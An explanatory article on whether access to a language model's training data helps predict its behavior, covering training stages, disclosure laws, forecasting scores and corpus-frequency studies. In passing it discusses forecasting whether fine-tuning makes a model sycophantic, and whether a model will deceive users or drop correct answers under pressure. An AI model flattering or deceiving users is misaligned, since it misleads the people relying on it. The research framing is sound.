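# Does inspectable training data make AI models more predictable?

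## What do inspectable data and predictable behavior mean?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time. Developers start with a mathematical function that has billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. They then run a training procedure that adjusts the weights until the function reproduces patterns in a very large collection of examples, called the training data. Nearly everything a model can do comes from this procedure rather than from rules written by developers, so it seems natural to suppose that someone who could read the examples could also predict how the model will behave.

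People who train models often share the intuition. In *The "it" in AI models is the dataset*, jbetker (2023) wrote after almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI that such models approximate their datasets "to an incredible degree". This is an impression from practice, not a measurement. According to *Datasets*, a chapter of an online machine learning textbook, even the slogan "garbage in, garbage out" understates the role of data, because a dataset also determines which problem practitioners end up solving. However, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, studied models whose training data had a narrow flaw and found that reading such data at face value is often not enough to tell whether the model will misbehave more broadly. These observations are compatible, because a model can depend almost entirely on its data even if a person who reads the data cannot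 work out what the model will do.

### How developers train a language model

AI models are trained in stages, and each stage uses different data. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) published the data for every stage.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model receives a passage and repeatedly predicts the next token, a short chunk of text that OpenAI puts at about three-quarters of an English word. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Olmo 3's pretraining mix contains 5.93 trillion tokens. Of these, 76.1% are from web pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive, 13.6% are from academic PDFs, and 6.9% are from computer code. Most of the rest is mathematical.

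Developers often add a phase called midtraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training that uses a smaller, more specialized dataset than pretraining. Olmo 3's midtraining used about 100 billion tokens, including a large share of mathematics, code and question answering, and some examples that already look like an assistant following instructions.

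At this point the model continues text fluently but does not reliably act as an assistant. Post-training is meant to change that. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on example prompts with good answers. The smaller of the two Olmo 3 models that reason at length before answering had about 2.27 million such examples. Training on preference data comes next. Each item is a prompt with two answers, one of them marked as better, and training makes the better answer more probable relative to the other. Ettinger and colleagues used 200,000 of these items. They took the preferred answer from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected one from a much smaller model of the same family, rather than asking anyone to judge each pair.

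The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a set of prompts, a checking program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Olmo 3 used roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. Because the answers are written during training, someone who inspects the data beforehand sees the prompts and the scoring rules, but has to guess what the model will write and which of its habits will earn high scores.

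The amount of training also affects how a model behaves. Ettinger and colleagues first stopped reinforcement learning for their 32-billion-parameter model at 750 steps, then later continued to 2,300 steps with the same prompts. The model's score on IFBench, a test of instruction following, rose from 47.6 to 68.1, and its safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6. To predict these scores, someone who had read every prompt would still have needed to know how long training would last.

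### What a reader can see

Inspectability is the extent to which people can read, search and interpret a model's training data and establish where the data came from. *daVinci-LLM* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts models into three tiers of openness. The most closed models are available only through an online interface. Open-weight models can be downloaded, but their developers keep the training data private. Developers of fully open models release the weights, the data and the training code. Access to the training data also varies, and five levels cover most cases.

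The lowest level is a description in prose. An example is Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which follows a form for models on the European Union market. It reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, lists Common Crawl, GitHub and Hugging Face among the public sources, and describes the private datasets as covering diverse domains. A reader can learn from it that the model trained on code and mathematics, but not how much of each.

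A list of sources with their proportions is more informative. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) points out that the technical report for Meta's Llama 1 model gave such a list, while later Llama reports gave only broader categories. It also notes that even a named source like "Common Crawl" doesn't show which pages the developers selected or what they did to them. Olmo 3's developers, for example, began with 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents and ended with about 3.15 billion in the training mix, roughly one in eighty.

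A sample lets a person read actual documents and see what is common in the corpus, but it can easily miss what is rare. The Olmo 3 release includes a small mix for cheaper experiments, with 104 million documents, about 2.7% of the 3.87 billion in the full mix. If the small mix were a random sample, a statement that occurs in ten documents of the full mix would be missing from it about 76% of the time. A searchable corpus removes this problem, since anyone can count how often a phrase occurs or establish that it is absent.

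The fullest level is a complete release of the data, the code that processed it, and the order in which the model was trained on it. The code lets other researchers rebuild the corpus with one component changed. The data order, together with checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), lets them connect a change in behavior to the text the model was trained on just before. Olmo 3 comes close, although its developers describe the data mixes they released as reconstructions of what the training runs sampled. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a Swiss open model, lists every training dataset for download, including the fine-tuning examples and preference pairs.

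Models described as "open" can differ in how inspectable their training data is. *Assessing data transparency* (Blankvoort, 2026) explains that the European Open Source AI Index accepts any one of four things as disclosure: a list of sources, the exact mixture, the filtering method or the full dataset. Each serves different people. For example, a list of sources mainly helps people with questions about rights, while the filtering method mainly helps those who want to replicate the work. Disclosure can also differ by training stage, as when a developer publishes the fine-tuning data but keeps the pretraining data private.

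Even a complete release is far too long for one person to read. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) combined 190 studies and estimated that adults read English non-fiction silently at 238 words a minute. Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens, at three-quarters of a word each, come to about 4.45 trillion words. Reading them without a pause would take about 35,500 years at that speed, or about 28,000 years for a fast reader at 300 words a minute.

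Post-training data are smaller but still large. At an assumed minute per example and eight hours a day, one person would need about 13 years to read the 2.27 million fine-tuning examples, and many contain long chains of reasoning that take much longer. Researchers also build small datasets for experiments, and at that rate one person could read 1,000 short examples in a little over two working days. To inspect anything larger, people have to search, count, sample, or have another model read the data, and they can only find what they thought to look for or happened to sample.

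Reading a document's content also doesn't establish its provenance, which is the record of who or what produced it, where developers obtained it and how they processed it. Many of the worked solutions in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data came from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The developers disclose this in their report, but a reader who saw only the solutions might not guess it, partly because the developers filtered out examples that mention other model developers. Qin and colleagues count Qwen (the family to which QwQ belongs) and DeepSeek among the open-weight models that withhold essential details of their pretraining. So a fully open model can learn from text generated by models whose own data is undisclosed.

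Provenance also includes how text was processed. Qin and colleagues label each of their data sources on a ten-level scale, from L0 to L9. From L0 to L3, developers collect, reformat and filter text without rewriting it. At L4, a model cleans up the text without adding information. At L5, a model adds explanations and missing reasoning steps, and the highest levels cover wholly synthetic material. Two passages on the same subject can read alike but belong to different levels, because one keeps its human author's wording while a model has added part of the argument to the other.

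### Four kinds of predictability

Behavioral predictability is how accurately someone can say what a model will do before observing it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) separates this from explanation after the fact: if a delivery robot fails to deliver a parcel, the question is whether anyone could have anticipated the failure. The paper also makes predictability relative to the forecaster. It defines unpredictability as the lowest average error that any forecaster within a given budget of data, time and computing power can reach:

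Q = min over p̂ in F of E[ S(p̂, v) ]

Here F is the set of forecasters that the budget allows, p̂ is a forecast, v is what happens, and S is a penalty for the gap between p̂ and v. A forecaster with more time or better tools may see a pattern that another misses. Predictable behavior can also be bad, since a model that always fails has an unpredictability of zero.

Researchers use the word for at least four different achievements.

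The most ambitious kind of prediction is forecasting a trait before training. Chen and colleagues give a forecaster a model, a fine-tuning dataset and a type of failure, such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The forecaster must estimate the probability that training on the dataset will make that failure clearly more common.

A developer may instead want to predict the effect of a data change. To choose the pretraining mix for Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models, each on a different blend of sources. For each task, they fitted a regression relating the blend to the score. They then used the regressions to predict how untried blends would perform. This kind of prediction is easier because the developer already has results from similar models.

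Whether repeated runs produce the same behavior is a property of the training process and doesn't depend on a forecaster. The developers of Olmo 3 ran midtraining of the 32-billion-parameter model twice in parallel. One run scored 66.8 in mathematics and 38.4 in coding, and the other scored 65.4 and 39.3. These gaps are small, but they matter for forecasting from data because the data cannot explain why two runs on the same data differ.

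The remaining kind of prediction is whether a finished model will succeed or fail on a particular input. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with imaginary self-driving cars that all have the same average performance, 62.5%. One car's performance depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, so a passenger who knows the route can tell whether to get in. Another car's failures follow no simple pattern in road or weather, so its average is of little use in deciding whether to take it on a particular trip.

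Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. A training process can be perfectly repeatable and still produce a trait that nobody who read the data predicted. A user can learn from experience which questions a model gets wrong without knowing anything about its training data.

### Two claims about data and behavior

The idea that open data make models more predictable covers two separate claims. The access claim is that observers can predict a given model better if they can inspect its training data. The curation claim is that models whose developers chose auditable data behave more predictably than models trained on unaudited web-scale data.

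To test the access claim, a researcher would ask forecasters to predict the same behaviors of the same model, but give only half of them the training data. The experiment would need to measure whether the data helps or hurts, and by how much, because real forecasters have limited time and can draw the wrong conclusions from what they read. An ideal forecaster would never do worse with the data, since they could ignore any information that didn't help.

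To test the curation claim, a researcher would train two models with the same design, size and procedure, one on audited data and one on unaudited data. The same forecasters would then predict the behavior of both models, and the researcher would compare how accurate they were for each. Researchers do not appear to have made this comparison.

The access claim and the curation claim need separate evidence. If forecasters do better on Olmo 3 once they can search its corpus, that supports the access claim, but they might gain just as much from searching a closed model's corpus if its developer let them. Olmo 3's data are public, but they have not all been audited. Three-quarters of its pretraining mix comes from a web crawl that automatic filters cleaned and nobody has read. Careful selection might make a model steadier for everyone, including people who never see the data, in which case the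 curation claim would be true even if access added nothing.

### How to score a forecast

Research on forecasting often uses two measures. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the behavior appeared and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a forecaster ranks cases. It is the chance that the forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the behavior appeared than to a randomly chosen case where it did not. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

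Suppose a forecaster reads five fine-tuning datasets and estimates, for each, the probability that it will make a model more sycophantic.

| Dataset | Forecast | Did sycophancy rise? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | yes | 0.01 |
| B | 60% | no | 0.36 |
| C | 40% | yes | 0.36 |
| D | 20% | no | 0.04 |
| E | 10% | no | 0.01 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.78, and dividing by five gives a Brier score of 0.156. For AUROC, we compare each "yes" with each "no", which makes six pairs. A ranks above B, D and E. C ranks above D and E but below B. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

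One measure can change without the other. If the forecaster had halved every probability, the order, and therefore the AUROC, would stay the same, but the Brier score would worsen to 0.209 because the forecasts for A and C would be much too low.

A Brier score also needs a baseline. A common one is 0.25, the score from always answering 50%, but it is easy to beat when a behavior is rare. In the main test set of Chen and colleagues, the failure being predicted emerged in about 22% of cases. A forecaster who knew only that rate and answered 22% every time would score about 0.17 without reading any data, and would have an AUROC of 0.5. Plain accuracy is even more misleading here, since always answering "no" would be right about 78% of the time.

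A score of zero is not always possible. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The best possible forecast is 70% on every toss, which scores 0.21 on average. The same limit would apply to a trait that appeared in seven of every ten training runs on identical data, even if the forecaster knew the data completely. A score of about 0.21 may therefore come from a poor forecaster or from a process that nobody could forecast better, and telling the two apart takes repeated training runs.

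## What can outsiders see of the data behind today's models?

Forecasters can only use the training data that a developer lets them see. For most leading commercial models, the developer publishes only a short document about the data. Researchers worked out what these documents should contain several years before ChatGPT, when many datasets were small enough for their creators to know well.

### Datasheets, data statements and data cards

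*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2018) proposed documenting datasets with datasheets like those that manufacturers supply with electronic components. In a datasheet, the creators of a dataset answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, which uses it suits, and who will maintain it. The same year, Bender and Friedman proposed data statements, which describe the variety of language in a dataset and the people who spoke, wrote or labeled it. If all the speakers in a dataset come from one region, a reader can guess that a speech recognizer trained on it will make more mistakes with other accents. Data cards, which Google researchers introduced in 2022, summarize a dataset for readers with different backgrounds and explain the decisions that shaped it.

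There is some evidence that datasheets change what practitioners notice. In a 2021 study, Karen Boyd asked machine-learning engineers to work on a problem with an unfamiliar dataset and gave only some of them a datasheet. Those who had one mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often. The engineers did not have to predict what a trained model would do, so the study is only indirect evidence that access to training data makes models more predictable.

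Many datasets lack basic documentation. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace where datasets come from, audited more than 1,800 text datasets and found that over 70% omitted some license information. A license takes one line to record, so facts that are harder to establish are probably missing at least as often. Many finished models lack documentation too. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an analysis of 32,111 documentation pages on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. The analysis found that only 44.2% of models had a model card, the standard page describing a model and its limits.

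Large corpora are also hard to document. According to Hugging Face's 2023 review *Training Data Transparency in AI*, developers published datasheets for several early large language models, including Google's first PaLM model and DeepMind's Gopher. But one document can give only limited information about a corpus of millions or trillions of texts. The creators of the Pile, a corpus that many researchers have used, partly avoided this problem by writing a separate datasheet for each major component. Readers can therefore see that legal opinions and chat logs, for example, came from different places and were processed differently. A single datasheet would tend to obscure these differences.

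### How software inspects a corpus

For anything finer than a datasheet, people have to use software. The simplest tool counts how many documents come from each website, how long they are, or how often a word or phrase appears. Raw counts of words that appear together can mislead, because common words often share a sentence by chance. Hugging Face offers a tool that corrects for this with a measure called normalized pointwise mutual information:

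nPMI(x, y) = log[ p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ] / −log p(x, y)

Here p(x) and p(y) are the shares of sentences that contain each word, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both. Suppose that in a million sentences "nurse" appears in 1,000, "she" in 100,000, and both together in 400. If the words were unrelated, they would appear together in about 100. The nPMI is about 0.18, where 0 means no association and 1 means neither word ever appears without the other. A reader might then suspect that the model tends to assume nurses are women, and could test that.

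Software can also look for duplicates. For exact copies, a program computes a short fingerprint of each document and groups the documents whose fingerprints match. Near-copies are harder to find. One common approach breaks each document into overlapping sequences of, say, five words, and measures how much two documents share:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two documents have 100 distinct sequences each and share 80, they have 120 distinct sequences between them, so J is 80/120, or 0.67. A corpus of a billion documents has about 500 quadrillion pairs, too many to compare one by one. A method called MinHash avoids this by giving every sequence a random-looking number and keeping only the smallest number in each document. The probability that two documents have the same smallest number equals J. A program can repeat this with different numberings to estimate J and compare only the documents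 that match often.

Finally, a search index, like the index of a book, records which documents contain each word, so a query does not require scanning the whole corpus again.

*What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar and colleagues, 2023) applied large-scale counting and search to ten corpora, totaling more than 35 terabytes, that developers had used to train well-known models. About half the documents in two of them, RedPajama and LAION-2B-en, were duplicates, so anyone who relied on RedPajama's total number of documents would have greatly overestimated how much distinct text it held. The researchers also found personal information, toxic language, machine-generated text, and questions from tests that developers use to measure models. The test questions matter for prediction because a model trained on them may score much better on those tests than on new questions of the same kind.

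All ten corpora were open to the researchers. Developers could also allow this kind of inspection without releasing their data. The Hugging Face review describes a search tool for ROOTS, the corpus behind the open model BLOOM. The tool returns short passages and hides potentially sensitive information, and the full corpus is available on request for particular research needs. Outsiders could use such a tool to check whether a corpus contains a given claim or test question, although they would have to trust that the tool covers all the data.

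### What leading developers disclose

The largest developers have generally disclosed less about their training data over time. In 2019, Google published everything needed to rebuild the web corpus behind its T5 models. For PaLM in 2022, it published a datasheet with some general documentation. According to Hugging Face, it published a single sentence about the data for PaLM 2 in 2023. Meta cut its description of the data to one paragraph for Llama 2, after a copyright lawsuit had cited its use of a collection of books to train the first Llama model.

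The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have run since 2023, measures disclosure more systematically. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Seven companies submitted reports on their flagship models, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time before discussing their disagreements.

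The average score was 40.69, down from 58 a year earlier. The fall is hard to interpret because 55 of the indicators were new and only nine had stayed the same. Five indicators cover the properties of the training data: its size, its mix of languages, its mix of subject areas, whether any third party has direct access to it, and whether outsiders could replicate it from the description. Companies scored 15% on these indicators on average, and eight, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored zero. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each scored one point, for disclosing size. So apart from IBM and Writer, which sells models to businesses, no company disclosed what share of its data was in each language or subject area.

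Companies scored somewhat better, at 31%, on 12 indicators about how they acquired their data. The difference between the two groups of indicators matters for prediction. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, earned 92% of the points for acquisition and none for properties, so a reader could learn much about where its data came from but not what the final mix contained. Some acquisition indicators, such as how a company pays data workers, matter for other reasons but would rarely help anyone predict what a model will do.

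No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results on, so outsiders could not tell how much to discount those results. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba release their models' weights, but averaged only 30 out of 100 on the whole index. IBM scored 95, earned every point for data, and was the only company to name the sources of its licensed data. Wan and colleagues conclude that much of the variation between companies reflects how much they prioritize transparency, since some disclosed a great deal despite the pressures on the industry.

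### What the law now requires

California and the European Union both require some disclosure. Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets, covering at least twelve topics. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the list from a federal court ruling. The law applies to systems released since January 1, 2022, and has no exemption for small companies. According to Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal (2026), in *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act*, it also covers companies that substantially modify or fine-tune other developers' models. It sets no penalties, but the state could probably enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law.

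The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, including open ones, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the required form, which covers every training stage, from pretraining to post-training. The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, while providers of older models have until August 2, 2027, to comply.

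| Information | California's AB 2013 | EU summary |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Sources or owners of the datasets | Names of large public datasets and of the most heavily crawled websites; for licensed data, only whether there is any and its type (text, image and so on) |
| Size | Number of data points, in ranges if the developer prefers | One of three ranges for each type |
| Proportions of each source | Not among the twelve topics | Not required |
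| Dates | When the developer collected and first used the data | Latest date of collection, and the period of any web crawling |
| Languages | Not among the twelve topics | A general description |
| Processing | Whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why | Steps to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content |
| Synthetic data | Whether the developer used it | Names of the models that produced it, if they are on the market |

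The EU form is more specific in several places, but its categories are still broad. For text, a provider reports whether it used less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Olmo 3's pretraining mix of 5.93 trillion tokens would fall in the same range as a mix of 2 billion.

Providers also don't have to name some of the datasets a forecaster would most want to know about. They have to name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type. If a developer used as much text as Olmo 3's pretraining mix, all from public datasets, the threshold would be about 178 billion tokens, more than all of Olmo 3's midtraining. Olmo 3's 2.27 million fine-tuning examples would reach it only if they averaged about 78,000 tokens each. The provider could therefore give only a general description of midtraining and fine-tuning datasets like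 these, even though they strongly influence how the assistant behaves.

The form also requires little detail about how providers filter data. Its section on removing illegal content explicitly excludes how they select data to make a model more capable. A provider that uses only part of a large public dataset must indicate its general approach to choosing that part, but need not disclose the rules themselves.

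Compliance was slow at first. For *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for every summary published by January 12, 2026 and found five. They found none from OpenAI, Google or Elon Musk's xAI. Anthropic has since published one for Claude Opus 5. The researchers scored the five summaries on 242 measures of qualities such as clarity, completeness and accessibility. Four passed, and Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. The summary for Apertus, the Swiss open model, received top marks throughout. The measures concern whether people can understand a summary and use it to exercise legal rights, so a high mark does not mean that anyone could use the summary to predict a model's behavior.

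The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can request documentation, obtain access to models for evaluation, demand corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Office may therefore see much more than the public does. The Commission plans to check whether providers have filled in the form for the public summaries properly, but not whether they trained on particular works.

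### What a reader could predict from a disclosure

According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI's disclosure under the California law covers its systems together rather than one at a time. It lists public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018.

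A reader of OpenAI's disclosure could expect the company's models to know a lot about widely published subjects, but anyone who has used one already knows that. The reader could not predict whether a particular model would flatter its users, which questions it would get wrong, or how it would differ from the previous version. They also could not predict much about how OpenAI's models would differ from xAI's, because xAI's disclosure also names broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material. Someone who read both documents would have little reason to move any forecast about the models away from the base rate.

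The EU form supports a few more predictions. A reader who knows the latest date of collection can predict that the model will not know about later events unless it can search for them. A description of the languages in the data gives some idea of where the model will be weak, but without proportions the reader can't tell how weak. The names of the models that generated synthetic data help a reader who already knows how those models behave, since the new model may have picked up some of their habits. Even a summary that met every requirement would give almost no basis for predicting whether a model will deceive a user or abandon a correct answer under pressure.

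California's defense of its law depends partly on a weak form of the access claim. According to Popular AI, the state argues that the summaries help people compare systems and work out where biases or limitations might come from. Judge Jesus Bernal, who refused xAI's request to block the law temporarily, found this plausible in March 2026. For example, before relying on a model for medical questions, a consumer might want to know whether it had trained on certain medical data. But he also wrote, in passages reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy, that the case might yet demonstrate "the limited utility of high-level dataset summaries" for important consumer decisions. He had no experiment to consult that compared how well people judge a model with and without such a summary. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run.

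### The case for secrecy

Developers have commercial reasons to disclose little about their training data. On December 29, 2025, xAI sued California over its training data law. In the complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI calls training datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public". The company argues that developers spend a lot of time and money finding good data, and that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect. It also argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling speech, and takes the company's property without compensation.

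The argument about rivals has some force for detailed disclosures. Anyone who reads Olmo 3's published proportions learns the result of its developers' experiments with data mixes without having to run them. The argument is much weaker for categories as broad as "public internet data", which rivals already know about. California replied that xAI had not identified any specific trade secret that it would have to publish. Judge Bernal made a similar point, complaining that the company had resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on November 18, 2026. The court had not ruled by November 28, and the law remains in force.

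Competition discourages developers from describing their data, and Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits do too. They mention that Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. A developer that names its sources may be giving evidence to people who want to sue it.

The Commission tried to accommodate trade secrets when it designed its form. According to its notice, the form protects commercially sensitive information about sources and the precise way in which providers curate data and train models. Forecasters need this information most. The proportions of each source, the filtering rules and the exact contents of the fine-tuning data affect how a model turns out, so they can help a rival build a similar one and could help an outsider predict its behavior. Broader public summaries are unlikely to resolve this conflict. Confidential access for auditors, or a search tool like the one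 for ROOTS, might do better, since an outsider could test a specific prediction without receiving the full details of the data and training.

### Contents without reasons

Will Orr (2026), a critic of the current laws, argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that even more detailed lists of what is in a dataset would reveal little about why it is there or how anyone could contest its inclusion. He gives the example of web crawlers, the programs that collect pages. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own, but outsiders don't know how these crawlers discover pages or decide which to collect first. Research on other crawlers suggests that such choices can favor older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. Orr also warns that documentation tends to make improvised decisions look orderly in hindsight, so readers can't see where developers might have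 chosen differently.

The laws require developers to give a few reasons for their data choices. Under AB 2013, for example, developers must explain how the datasets serve the system's purpose and why they cleaned or modified the data. But they can do this in a sentence, and Orr argues that a sentence conceals the judgment calls.

Orr is concerned with accountability, and his argument is weaker when applied to prediction. A developer's reasons affect a model mainly through the data and training choices they lead to. A forecaster who knew all of those choices and the data, and could work out their consequences, would gain nothing more from the reasons. Real forecasters see only part of the data and can't fully work out its effects, so reasons can help them fill in the rest. For instance, Olmo 3's developers removed fine-tuning examples that mention other model developers. A reader who knew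 why could predict that the finished model would be less likely to claim that another company had made it, and could test this by asking the model who made it.

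## Do counts from the corpus predict what a model knows and memorizes?

Someone who has a model's whole training corpus can count how often a fact, a number or a passage appears in it. We might expect the model to do better on what appears often, and researchers have tested this on factual questions, arithmetic and word puzzles. They have also tried to predict which passages a model will reproduce word for word, which is harder.

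### Frequent and rare facts

A fact is hard to count because it can be worded in many ways. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) instead counted the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" They found the mentions with an entity linker, a program that matches names in a text to entries in a database of people, places and things. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

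Accuracy rose steeply with these counts. The largest version of BLOOM correctly answered about 25% of trivia questions that had around ten relevant documents in its corpus, and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000. This was not simply because questions about rare facts were harder, since on a second set of questions, people who could read the background text did best on the ones with the fewest relevant documents.

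To test whether the documents caused the difference, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on the C4 web corpus. They picked 100 questions at each level of frequency, deleted every relevant document (about 30% of the corpus) and trained the model again. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that had many relevant documents in the original corpus. It changed little on questions that had few, which the first model had mostly got wrong.

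The counts predicted accuracy even though they were rough. The researchers read 300 of the documents they had counted as relevant and found that only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, while another 27% contained some. Simpler counts were worse predictors. When the two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents that mentioned only Dante, or only Florence, did not correlate with accuracy.

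### Arithmetic and ciphers

Arithmetic should depend less on frequency, since the same method works for every number. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, asked GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50. They ranked the first numbers by how often they appear in the Pile, GPT-J's training corpus, and defined a performance gap:

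Δ = accuracy on the most frequent 10% − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of the multiplications right overall, but the gap was 77.6 percentage points. For addition, it got 88.2% right, with a gap of 16.8 points. Accuracy was over 20 points higher when the first number was 24 than when it was 23, although even the rarer numbers in the study appear millions of times in the Pile.

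Part of the gap may arise because round numbers such as 10 and 20, which are common in text, are also easy to multiply. Razeghi and colleagues did not retrain the model to separate the effect of frequency from the effect of easier arithmetic. In one task, converting decades to years, the gap nearly disappeared once the prompt included eight examples. That task only requires adding a zero, so the model had probably picked up a rule that works equally well for common and rare numbers.

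McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted failures from the training objective without counting anything in the model's own corpus. They started from the fact that language models learn to continue text with whatever is probable. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an output given an input is proportional to two factors:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

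The first factor measures how well the output fits the input, and the second how likely the output is as a piece of text. Only one output fits a ciphered message, so the second factor should not matter. But a model that decodes imperfectly will treat several outputs as possible, and it will then tend to choose the one that is most likely as text. McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted that models would make more mistakes when the correct answer is an unlikely piece of text.

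The researchers tested this with sentences from a news site and less probable versions of the same sentences. They made the least probable versions by replacing some words with unlikely ones, then shuffling every word except the first and last. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. When it had to reverse a list of words, its accuracy was 97% for probable answers and 53% for improbable ones. The researchers also predicted that models would do worse on rare versions of a task. GPT-4 correctly decoded one sentence when each letter had moved 13 places, a cipher that is common online. When the letters of the same sentence had moved 12 places, which is rarer, it gave the wrong answer, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

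These predictions succeeded even though OpenAI has not released GPT-4's training data. They are good evidence that training data shape behavior, but weak evidence that being able to inspect the data makes a model more predictable, because McCoy and colleagues needed only a general idea of what people write on the internet. The researchers also predicted only which of two tasks would be harder for GPT-4, not how often it would fail at either.

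That caution proved wise when OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. But its accuracy on common and rare tasks was now almost the same. For example, it scored 100% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% at forming them from the second letters. A difference reappeared when the researchers made some tasks harder, for instance by asking o1 to sort words that all began with the same letter. A forecast of o1's results based on GPT-4's would have been right about which tasks were harder but badly wrong about how much harder they were.

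### Why the same count can lead to different answers

More recent studies of open models found the same pattern. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that in OLMo, an earlier family of fully open models from the Allen Institute, the logarithm of a fact's frequency strongly predicts whether the model recalls it, across languages and from early in training. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) studied how OLMo represents relations such as a country's largest city. The more often the two names appeared together in the training data, the closer the model came to representing the relation as a linear function (r = 0.82). This suggests that frequency affects how a model stores facts as well as whether it answers correctly.

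However, the effect of a count depends on how long the model has trained. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. OLMo 2's pretraining corpus mentions France about 211 million times and Brazil about 67 million times, so a model that relies on frequency will wrongly choose France. At each checkpoint, the researchers fitted a regression that predicted the model's choices from which name had appeared more often in training so far, which came first in the question, and which country was larger. They then measured how much less accurate the regression became without each factor.

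In small models that the researchers trained themselves, frequency best predicted the models' answers at first, then position in the question, and finally the correct answer. When the researchers changed the text so that all countries appeared about equally often, the first phase became much weaker and the models learned the task sooner, which shows that the uneven frequencies were a cause. The phases came in the same order in OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, although not every phase appeared in every task. A forecast based only on the counts would therefore be right about an early checkpoint but often wrong about the finished model. Some of the bias remained late in training, when the small models were still more accurate if the correct country was the more frequent one.

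Counts made by text search can also be wrong. A search for a standard name such as "Buffalo, New York" misses passages that say only "the city", while a search for every alternative name returns many passages about something else. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) instead labels every person, place and other entity in a copy of English Wikipedia, including indirect mentions such as "the team", and trains models on that text. As the number of results grew, the share that were correct fell to 27% for one search that used alternative names but stayed above 97% for the labels.

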